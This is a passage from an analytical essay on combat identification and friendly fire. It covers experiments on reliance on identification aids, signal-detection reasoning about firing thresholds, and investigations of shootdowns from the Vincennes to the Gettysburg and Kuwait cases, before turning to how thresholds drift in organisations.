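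Even the 60% aid roughly halved the total number of friends shot, although Kogler warns that an unreliable aid may increase friendly fire if soldiers misuse it. The aid failed to recognise two friends in each run, or 24 at each light level, and no soldier using it shot more than two friends in a run. That suggests the soldiers shot only friends the aid had failed to recognise. If so, they shot 38% of the unrecognised friends in the best light, 50% in the middle condition and 71% in near darkness, compared with 33%, 37% and 68% of all friends when they had no aid.

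A friend without a working transponder may therefore have been slightly worse off than if nobody had used the aid. With only 24 such friends at each light level, the difference could be chance, but the theory predicts it. An "unknown" response raised the odds that a target was a threat from 2:1 to 5:1, so the soldier had good reason to accept weaker visual evidence. The aid protects people who carry a transponder, but an "unknown" counts against anyone who doesn't, including every civilian on a real battlefield.

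The soldiers also estimated how much they had relied on the aid rather than their eyes. With the 60% aid, their estimate was 40% in the best light and 77% in near darkness. Relying on it more in the dark makes sense, because they could see less. But the aid was no better at recognising friends in the dark than in the light, so they should also have become less certain about the targets it labelled unknown.

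### A map that is ten seconds old

Blue-force tracking shows soldiers where their friends are as dots on a map, using positions that the friends' devices report over a network. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested such a map and a rifle-mounted IFF in the same kind of simulated town as their earlier experiment. Twenty-four people guarded a checkpoint with no aid, with a light on the rifle that turned blue when they queried a friend, and with a handheld map. With either aid, they shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends than they did with no aid, and neither aid was reliably better.

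People in earlier pilot studies had been very reluctant to shoot, so Bryant and Smith told these participants that enemy fighters were planning to attack an orphanage. Because this makes failing to shoot an enemy more serious, the error rates are a poor guide to those at real checkpoints, although comparisons between the conditions are still fair.

In a second experiment, another 24 people had the map in all four blocks. It was up to date in the first and last blocks. In the second and third, it showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier, and participants learned of the lag only before the third. They shot more than 90% of the enemies in every block, but they shot significantly more friends in both lagged blocks, and the warning made no detectable difference.

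With a ten-second lag, the map shows a walking person about 15 metres behind their true position. A friend who has just come round a corner still appears behind it, so the figure in the rifle's sights has no dot. A user who assumes that no dot means no friend makes the same mistake as one who assumes that silence means an enemy. Someone who knows about the lag could correct for this by looking for a dot 15 metres back along the figure's path, but that takes time and attention.

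The order of the blocks weakens the result about the warning. Everyone received the warning after a block with an unannounced lag, when they may already have been in the habit of trusting the map. Tiredness doesn't explain the errors, because they fell again in the last block. Participants always had a map, so the experiment can't show whether a late map is worse than none. The lag was also shorter than the several minutes that Bryant and Smith say is typical of tracking systems.

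They describe the effect of the lag as a shift towards shooting. As in their earlier paper, their printed formula for bias has the opposite sign to their interpretation, but this time the raw rates support the interpretation. If people shoot as many enemies as before and more friends, they have become more willing to shoot. The same pattern implies that they also became worse at telling friends from enemies, a change the experiment may have been too small to detect.

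### Following the aid too often or too seldom

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to prefer one's own judgment to an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more reliable. Some researchers call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse".

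Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) measured misuse and disuse in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*. They showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Students worked unaided or with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The misuse rate was 27% and the disuse rate was 13%, and misuse was more common at all three levels of reliability.

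Misuse did not necessarily cause more errors than disuse, because the number of chances for each depends on the aid's accuracy. Suppose the rates are shares of the slides on which each error was possible. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, users have nine chances to ignore good advice (disuse) for every chance to follow bad advice (misuse). At the average rates, 100 slides would then produce about 12 errors of disuse and 3 of misuse. With the 60% aid, there would be about 8 of disuse and 11 of misuse. Urging users to be sceptical would therefore make sense with the least accurate aid but could increase errors with the most accurate one.

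Users may misjudge an aid because nobody has told them how reliable it is. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) told some users the aid's reliability, and those users adjusted their threshold more appropriately than users who weren't told. But disclosure doesn't seem to solve the problem completely. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) list this study among several in which users moved their threshold in the right direction after the aid's verdict, but not far enough.

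Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with a total of 113 people. Participants judged whether a pattern of dots was mostly orange or mostly blue, with help from an aid they knew was right 93% of the time. They were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, which is less than the 93% they would have achieved by copying the aid every time.

They could have done better still by combining the aid's judgment with their own. If two judges make independent errors and the user gives each the right weight, their joint discriminability is

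√(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

The participants' d′ was about 2 and the aid's was 3. Combining the two optimally would give a d′ of 3.6, or about 96% correct answers, but to do that a user needs to know how strong the aid's evidence is in each case. In two of the experiments, the aid showed a number for the strength of its evidence along with its verdict. Participants who saw the number did no better than those who saw only the verdict. They knew that a higher number meant stronger evidence but not what any particular number meant, so a clearer scale might have helped. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that users will make good use of a confidence figure just because it is on the screen.

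### West Point cadets and the public

Most of the people in these laboratory studies had no military training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Respondents used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

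The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, where respondents could see all the features they needed. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Some of that gap may be due to skill rather than attitudes to automation. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. With two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove part of this difference, but each score came from only five trials.

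Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%), and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This conclusion looks doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. The AI would have been right in about 258 of these, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion, apparently because the cadet did not switch. Most of those cadets had probably answered correctly at first and had no reason to switch.

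The survey also varied what respondents knew about the adviser. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference in either group. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%. The apparent automation bias may therefore be mostly a willingness to take advice from either source.

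Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and all the cadets attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets also answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The survey could not measure errors of omission, and wrong answers had no consequences. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show how a cadet would respond to an alert after hundreds of others during a night watch.

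### Aids that raise more alarms

An aid that gives a yes-or-no verdict has its own threshold. Designers of mine-detection systems usually set it low, because a missed mine can sink a ship. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested how that choice affects the user. Seventy students looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. They used two versions of an aid, both right 83% of the time but with different mixes of errors. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two by Bayes' rule.

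| | Strict version | Lax version |
|---|---|---|
| Mines flagged | 78% | 90% |
| Empty images flagged | 12% | 24% |
| Flags that are correct if half the images contain a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Flags that are correct if 1% of the images contain a mine | 6% | 4% |

Students who did not know the false alarm rate reported mines more readily when they had the lax version of the aid. Their threshold moved by 0.11 standard deviations, about a fifth as far as the aid's threshold. Nothing about the mines had changed, so changing the aid's threshold had also moved the students' threshold without their knowledge. The threshold barely moved among students who knew the rate.

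That is a good argument for disclosure, but the instructions said to expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% of "the trials", when those were the rates for empty images and the rates for all trials were half as high. A student who took the instructions literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as the aid gave, which may have encouraged some of the caution.

The aid did not help the students find mines. After some practice, they were right 84% of the time without it, 81% with the strict version and 82% with the lax one. The students were novices, and experienced sonar operators might have spotted more of the aid's mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, another study of undersea threats, also found that alert participants did no better with automatic cues than without them. When tired, they became more confident in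 their false alarms.

Frequent false alarms can teach users to ignore an aid even when it is right, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The effect is strongest when few flags are correct, and the bottom row of the table suggests this will be the case in most real waters. If 1% of the images contain a mine, about 15 in 16 of the strict version's flags are wrong. A 6% chance of a mine is still a very good reason to look again, but a user who has already rechecked fifteen rocks will probably look less carefully at the next object.

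Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more harm to trust. Knocton and colleagues cite evidence that false alarms do, because users notice them more. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a study of pill recognition, cites research in which misses did more harm. The answer may depend on the work, since a false alarm delays a pharmacist only briefly, while a missed error could poison a patient. The students in Knocton and colleagues' study trusted the two versions of the aid equally, but they received no feedback on their answers while using it, so they had little chance to notice its false alarms. They trusted the aid more when they knew its false alarm rate.

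An aid that only detects targets can still influence judgments of their identity. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) gave 28 soldiers in a virtual environment a system that highlighted people. In some conditions it was more likely to highlight hostile figures, and in others friendly ones, so a highlight was also a clue to allegiance. The system helped the soldiers find targets, especially at night. Their threshold for identifying a highlighted figure shifted with the system's bias, but less than it should have, much as people under-react to base rates. Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling soldiers about a known bias may help them identify targets.

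### The combined threshold

Engineers set the aid's threshold for calling a track hostile, and the operator has a separate one. Whether the ship fires depends on both thresholds and on how the crew combines the two judgments. Suppose an aid flags 93% of hostile tracks and 7% of harmless ones as hostile, and an operator working alone would flag 85% and 15%. Neither is biased towards calling tracks hostile or harmless. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

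| Rule | Hostile tracks engaged | Harmless tracks engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the operator | 85% | 15% |
| Follow the aid | 93% | 7% |
| Fire only if both say hostile | 79% | 1% |
| Fire if either says hostile | 99% | 21% |

Discriminability is about 3.1 under both of the last two rules. Only the threshold differs, and it makes the crew twenty times as likely to fire at a harmless aircraft under one as under the other. If the navy approves the aid and trains the operator but never specifies how to resolve a disagreement between them, the crew will resolve it by habit.

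The operator's threshold may also depend on the aid's verdict. Bartlett and McCarley describe a standard model in which the user demands less evidence after the aid says yes and more after it says no. The false alarm rate of the pair is then

F = A × Y + (1 − A) × N

where A is the aid's false alarm rate, and Y and N are the operator's false alarm rates after a yes and after a no. The same formula gives the hit rate if hit rates replace the false alarm rates.

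Suppose the engineers lower the aid's threshold so that it catches 98% of hostile tracks. It then also flags 20% of harmless tracks, but the engineers expect the operator to reject most of these. If the operator examines each flagged track as carefully as before and never fires without a flag, the pair engages 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%, of harmless tracks. If the operator is busy and approves every flag, the pair engages 20% of them. If the operator is tired of false alarms and acts on only half of the flagged hostile tracks, the pair engages 49% of hostile tracks, far fewer than the aid or the operator would alone.

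Nobody in this example decided that 20% of harmless tracks or half of the hostile ones was acceptable. The engineers chose a low threshold because they expected a person to check the result, and the operator may have checked less carefully because engineers had tested the aid. Each choice is reasonable given what one side assumes about the other. A software update can disrupt the balance again, and the student results in the mine experiment suggest that users who don't know about such a change may adjust their own threshold to match it.

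Assuming independent errors also overstates the benefit of requiring the operator and the aid to agree. The same haze can mislead both a camera and an eye, and seeing the aid's verdict first may influence how the operator interprets the track. If the operator agreed with the aid every time it wrongly flagged a harmless track, requiring agreement would give a false alarm rate of 7% instead of 1%, the same as the aid alone.

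A navy can find the real threshold only by testing the aid and its operators together on tracks whose identity it knows, with realistic workloads and base rates, and counting all four outcomes. Separate tests would give false alarm rates of 7% for the aid and 15% for the operator, which would not be enough to tell whether the pair would fire at 1% of harmless aircraft or 21%. After the joint test, the navy can adjust the aid's threshold or the rule for disagreements until the joint error rates are acceptable. A company whose staff approve an AI agent's requests needs the same kind of test.

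## Investigations of shootdowns: what went wrong with identification

Combat shows how crews and their identification aids perform together, but nobody counts all four outcomes (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections). Most well-documented cases are false alarms, because investigations follow the shootdown of a friendly or civilian aircraft. These cases can be compared by asking what evidence the crew had, how common it thought hostile contacts were, which error it feared more, and whether it had time to check.

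### The Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea, protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. At 11:25 p.m. GMT, the cruiser fired a missile at one of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets, which was coming in to land. Within about a minute, it fired another at a second Super Hornet. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times, which drew on the investigation the Navy published in December 2025.

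The Gettysburg should have been able to identify the jets as friendly automatically, through their replies to its IFF queries and through Link 16, a data network on which ships and aircraft report their positions and identities. Both systems had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 was down that evening from about six until just after nine. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several intermittent IFF faults from the investigation, including a display that sometimes showed out-of-date replies and sometimes failed to match replies to the radar tracks that ships in the group share. A helicopter landing on the cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble.

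The jets therefore appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". The watch had just changed. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF was faulty, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply.

After some messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged, observers on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed that every friendly jet had landed. The ship had not taken part in planning the strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding that members of the watch did not understand the timing of the operation or the plan for the jets' return.

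That belief changes the odds more than any radar reading is likely to. A US official told TWZ, for *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, that the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. Suppose, for illustration, that the contacts that might be cruise missiles were two real ones and the three returning jets. Three in five would then be friendly. If the watch is 95% sure that all the jets have landed, the share of friendly contacts it should expect falls to

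(0.05 × 3) / (2 + 0.05 × 3) ≈ 7%

If a crew is completely sure of an identification, it gives every alternative a probability of zero, and nothing on the screen can raise that probability, as with the pilot in Greitzer and Andrews's example.

The crew had good reason to fear a miss more than a false alarm. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that the strike group had spent several hours defending itself against real missiles and drones, and a carrier has about 5,000 people on board. Suppose a missile that hits a ship does 20 times as much harm as the loss of a jet and its crew, and that other defences would stop three out of four missiles that the Gettysburg left alone. A miss is then 5 times as bad as a false alarm, so the expected-cost threshold for firing is 1/6, or about 17%.

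At that threshold, a crew that cannot check an unidentified contact should fire even if it knows that three in five such contacts are friendly. The case against the Gettysburg crew's decision therefore depends on whether the crew could have checked, and the investigators concluded that it could. Sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to the findings quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

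Fortune (2024) noted soon after the shootdown that Houthi fire had at times left sailors only seconds to decide. But the cruiser could have made the most useful check before any contact appeared, by asking the carrier's controllers, who were bringing the jets in to land, how many were still in the air. A crew can use quiet periods to test beliefs that apply to every contact, and its belief about how many jets were still airborne was important enough to test. The captain had some warning that the plan had changed. He told investigators that he was surprised when commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group, and he had called his superiors about it.

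The second shot is harder to excuse. At 11:25, the strike group's legal adviser noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. They also concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at the second jet.

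The watch had classified both contacts with the same faulty equipment and the same belief that nobody was left in the air, so evidence that the first was friendly meant the second identification was probably wrong too. In American air defence, an order to "hold fire" includes destroying missiles already in flight, so the shots could still be stopped after launch, but only if someone gave the order within seconds. That would have required a standing rule to stop all firing at once on any report of friendly fire and investigate afterwards. The risk of such a rule is that a real missile may arrive during the pause.

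### The Stark and the Vincennes, 1987 and 1988

The US Navy had lost 37 sailors in the Persian Gulf on a ship that held its fire. On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which did not fire a shot in its defence.

The watch had correctly identified the aircraft as Iraqi but misjudged what the pilot would do. Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and they had never attacked an American warship, so the apparent base rate of attack was close to zero. The United States was also on fairly good terms with Iraq, and shooting down an Iraqi jet would have had serious diplomatic consequences.

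The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules of engagement already allowed the captain to defend his ship. It criticised the crew for doing too little before they had to decide whether to fire. The crew sent radio warnings late and got no answer. They could also have turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, switched on its close-in gun, or locked a fire-control radar on the jet as a warning. These steps would have done almost no harm if the jet had flown past as usual, so the crew did not need to be close to certain of an attack before taking them. Iraq apologised and said that its pilot had mistaken the Stark for an Iranian ship.

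On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite error when they mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship fired two missiles at the Airbus, which was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The Aegis combat system recorded data from the ship's sensors, so Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the recording with what the crew remembered and reported.

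| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by members of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | climbing throughout, about 12,000 feet when the ship fired | descending towards the ship |
| Speed | about 380 knots when the ship fired | about 450 knots |
| Transponder | a civilian code | a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |

The investigators found that the system had the altitude right, but the people reading it reported something different. They thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part. A naval expert quoted in American Homefront Project (2025) draws a different lesson from this case, that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive".

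The false transponder report probably occurred because the operator had left the IFF query aimed at Bandar Abbas airfield after the airliner took off. Both civilian and military aircraft used the field, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply that he attributed to the Airbus.

The crew's expectations made the report easy to believe. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, F-14s had recently arrived at Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. A sailor who checked the airline timetable found no flight that seemed to match, partly because the airliner had left almost half an hour late. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged him. But after the attack on the Stark, captains in the Gulf knew that failing to stop a hostile aircraft could kill members of their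 crew.

The military code, the descent and the high speed would have looked to the captain like separate signs of an attack. If each is 10 times as probable from a fighter as from an airliner, and the three are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 1,000. But once someone had announced an F-14, that may have influenced how other people read the remaining figures, much as a message about a gun changed how participants in Johnson and colleagues' experiment read a photograph. If the later reports followed from the first, the combined ratio was little more than 10.

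The captain had barely enough time to check whether the aircraft was a threat. About 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed between when he became aware of it as a possible threat and when he decided to fire. Two altitude readings a few seconds apart would have shown that it was climbing, but the large displays in front of him did not show altitude. A sailor had to read the number from a small screen and work out the trend himself. The investigators recommended changing the display. The crew also broadcast warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, and took the lack of an answer as another sign of a threat. This was weak evidence, because an airline pilot who heard a warning to an unidentified aircraft might not have known that it was meant for him.

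The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. His decision was easier because he was not in a gun battle at the time, but it is still a rare recorded case of a correct rejection on almost the same evidence.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

The Vincennes had one aircraft to identify, but ground-based Patriot missile batteries had to deal with tens of thousands of friendly flights during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

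The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in January 2005. The board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, all successful or probably successful, and 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engagement. About 60 Patriot units were in the region, and one flight could pass several of them. The board therefore estimated that there were millions of occasions when a battery might observe a friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could lead to deaths.

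The table shows how many friendly aircraft the batteries would shoot down at several error rates, assuming that they also engage all nine missiles.

| Wrong engagements per friendly sortie | Friendly aircraft shot down, on average | Friendly share of everything engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the rate in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

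The batteries engaged only 0.005% of friendly sorties, but almost one in five of the objects they engaged was a friendly aircraft. If they had wrongly engaged one in 100,000 friendly sorties, the chance of shooting down at least one friendly aircraft during the war would still have been about a third. To show in advance, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was that low, testers would have needed about 300,000 friendly sorties without an error, seven times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

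The board attributed the shootdowns to Patriot units operating in a way suited to heavy missile attacks. Their procedures were largely automatic, and their operators had learned to trust the software. This makes sense when missiles arrive too fast for people to keep up and most incoming objects are hostile. The actual attacks were few and scattered, so operators had more time to examine each object, and a suspicious object was far more likely to be friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also criticised the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which had performed badly in training exercises before the war, but which nobody had fixed.

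The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. A descending jet could therefore meet them. The Tornado also failed to answer the IFF query, probably because its transponder had lost power. New Lines Magazine reports that the American crew lacked a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shootdown. According to the British inquiry, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily get wider air traffic information.

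The operators had about a minute to respond to what they believed was a missile coming straight at them, and failing to intercept it would probably have killed them. The inquiry thought that if they had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Waiting could have killed them only if the object was a missile, so the risk depended on how likely a missile was to begin with. The crew had little idea how likely it was because their training had concentrated on generic threats. A commander who knew how few such missiles Iraq could launch, and how many coalition jets were returning over the battery, might have told crews to wait.

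### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. The first official account, US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which most readers would take to mean ground-launched missiles. Within days, press reports pointed instead to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises these reports, which cited unnamed sources saying that one fighter had launched three missiles, and notes that Central Command declined to comment.

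Neither government seems to have published findings since. In May, Air Force Times (2026) named the Kuwaiti fighter as the shooter without qualification, in an article about a list of aircraft losses that the Congressional Research Service compiled from open sources. The September version of that list, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, attributes the loss only to friendly fire over Kuwait. Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* on 24 September that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Kuwaiti fighter is the most likely shooter, but the claim has become firmer mainly through repetition.

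The answers to the four questions are correspondingly limited. On what evidence the pilot had, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF and that nobody has explained why it did not prevent the attack. The pilot may not have sent a query, the systems may not have been compatible that morning, or he may have received an answer and fired anyway. Each possibility would require a quite different remedy.

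The pilot had reason to expect enemies. Central Command said Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. He also had reason to fear letting an attacker through. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* mentions a drone that reached a base and killed six Americans, though the pilot may not have known about it. But a high base rate of drones is a poor reason to fire at a fast jet, because fast jets don't look or fly like drones.

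A check may well have been possible. By Central Command's timing, the incident happened just after seven in the morning in Kuwait, in daylight. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that seems to show the Hornet attacking at least one F-15E from within visual range. If the footage is genuine, the pilot could probably have recognised the aircraft type. But pilots can misidentify aircraft even at close range. In 1994, American fighter pilots flew past two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq and mistook them for Iraqi ones.

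The three losses should probably count as one identification error, because a pilot who has decided that a formation is hostile has little reason to reconsider between the first aircraft and the third.

In a later case, on 4 December 2026, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian drones and missiles had earlier threatened ships in the area. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). A full investigation is under way, and it is not yet clear whether anything hit the jet.

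### Selection and hindsight

IFF was faulty on the Gettysburg, performed badly in the Patriot units and failed to protect the jets over Kuwait, but these cases alone don't establish that broken IFF causes shootdowns. In TWZ's account of the Gettysburg investigation, a Navy officer told reporters that the cruiser's IFF problem existed "across the board" and that more than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. Most of those ships did not shoot down a friendly jet. The fault may still have made a shootdown much more likely, but measuring the effect would require comparing nights with and without it, including the many on which nothing happened.

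Investigators almost never examine near misses. An expert quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* says that they happen "all the time", and the article mentions that a German warship fired on an American drone in 2024. The Gettysburg investigation covers the second Super Hornet largely because a missile had already hit the first. If both missiles had missed, the decisions would have been just as bad, but the public might have learned much less about them.

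Investigations also leave out correct decisions to fire. Another crew with faulty IFF and an unknown contact may have fired on equally weak evidence and destroyed a real missile, and nobody would have convened an inquiry. A navy that learned only from mistaken shootdowns would keep raising its threshold for firing without knowing how many real attacks it would then fail to stop. If it learned only from the Stark, it would keep lowering the threshold without knowing how many mistaken shootdowns that would cause.

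Hindsight distorts the record in another way. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people how likely various outcomes of a historical conflict had been, and those who already knew the result rated it as more likely than those who did not. Similarly, an investigator who knows the contact was a Super Hornet will find the signs of one easier to see. The Gettysburg investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. A fair assessment also needs the data points that suggested a missile, and an estimate of how often the same mixture of signs appears when a missile is coming.

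The investigators also had months to gather facts scattered among several ships and dozens of people. They judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and TWZ quotes their view that it was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. Fogarty's investigators used a more lenient standard in 1988. They found that the captain of the Vincennes had acted prudently given the information he used, the short time and his belief that his ship was in danger, although much of that information was false. The verdicts differ partly because the standards did, so they are not enough to conclude that the Gettysburg's captain made the worse decision.

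Secrecy makes such comparisons even harder. The Navy blacked out many passages of the Gettysburg report, which Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) describes as the most heavily redacted of the four it published that day. Outsiders cannot reconstruct exactly what the captain heard in the last minute, so they cannot estimate how sure he should have been.

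The Navy could reduce the effects of both selection and hindsight by replaying such incidents to crews who do not know the outcome. It would mix the recordings from the Gettysburg with recordings of real missiles and of uneventful nights, and count how often the crews fired. If most crews also fired at the returning jets, replacing the captain would do little to prevent another shootdown.

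## Studies of organisations and operators: how thresholds drift under pressure

Replaying an incident would show how readily a crew fires today, but not whether it would have fired a year earlier. Researchers who study accidents often find that people had come to act on weaker evidence than their rules required, even though the rules had not changed. They call this drift, but they use the word for several different changes.

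### Three changes that look alike

Take the ship's crew from the earlier examples, with a rule to fire only when it is at least 80% sure. It meets 1,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile, and its discriminability (d′) is 2. The same rule can go wrong in three ways:

- **Cut-off drift.** The crew gradually starts firing when it is only 50% sure.
- **Belief drift.** The crew still demands 80%, but after a tense month it believes that 30% of tracks are hostile, when the true share is still 10%.
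- **Evidence drift.** The sensors get noisier and d′ falls to 1.5, but the crew fires at the same score as before. The Gettysburg's unrepaired IFF is a real case of failing evidence.

| Crew | Hostile aircraft engaged | Harmless aircraft engaged | Stated confidence in its weakest case | True probability in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 21 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Cut-off drift | 46 | 16 | 50% | 50% |
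| Belief drift | 45 | 15 | 80% | 51% |
| Evidence drift | 28 | 16 | 80% | 45% |

Each change makes the crew about seven times as likely to fire at a harmless aircraft, so a navy that counts only wrongful engagements can't tell which one has occurred. Cut-off drift requires enforcing the rule, belief drift requires a better briefing, and evidence drift requires a repair. Asking the crew how sure it was would expose only cut-off drift, because crews with either of the other two kinds believe they are following the rule.

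Beliefs about how bad each kind of error would be can drift too. If the rule requires a crew to be "reasonably certain" rather than 80% certain, the crew may accept less evidence as it comes to fear a miss more, and still think it is complying.

### Practical drift and the Black Hawks

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of a US radar aircraft was supposed to be controlling the traffic and had spoken to the helicopter crews earlier that morning.

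In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook attributed the shootdown to "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from what the written procedures require. Planners write rules for the worst case, when every unit depends on the others. On most days the units hardly affect each other, so the rules seem needlessly strict and each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing bad happens, and newcomers learn the adapted rules as normal. Each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules, and the mismatch does no harm until the units depend on each other again.

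In Iraq, the written plan required fighters to sweep the zone before anyone else entered it, but Army helicopters sometimes went in first. The Black Hawks were using the IFF code and radio frequency meant for flights outside the zone, so the F-15s' first IFF query got no answer. A second type of query gave the lead pilot a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. He flew past to identify the helicopters by sight and reported Hinds, Soviet-designed helicopters that Iraq used. His wingman answered "Tally two", which the lead pilot took as agreement, although it means only that the wingman could see two aircraft.

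Most of this is evidence drift and belief drift. The wrong code and frequency removed signals that would have identified the helicopters, and the plan led the pilots to think that no friendly aircraft could be there. The pilots might have required as much certainty as any earlier pilot and still have fired. Telling pilots to be more careful would not have corrected the codes, the frequencies or the false belief.

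### How a shortcut becomes normal

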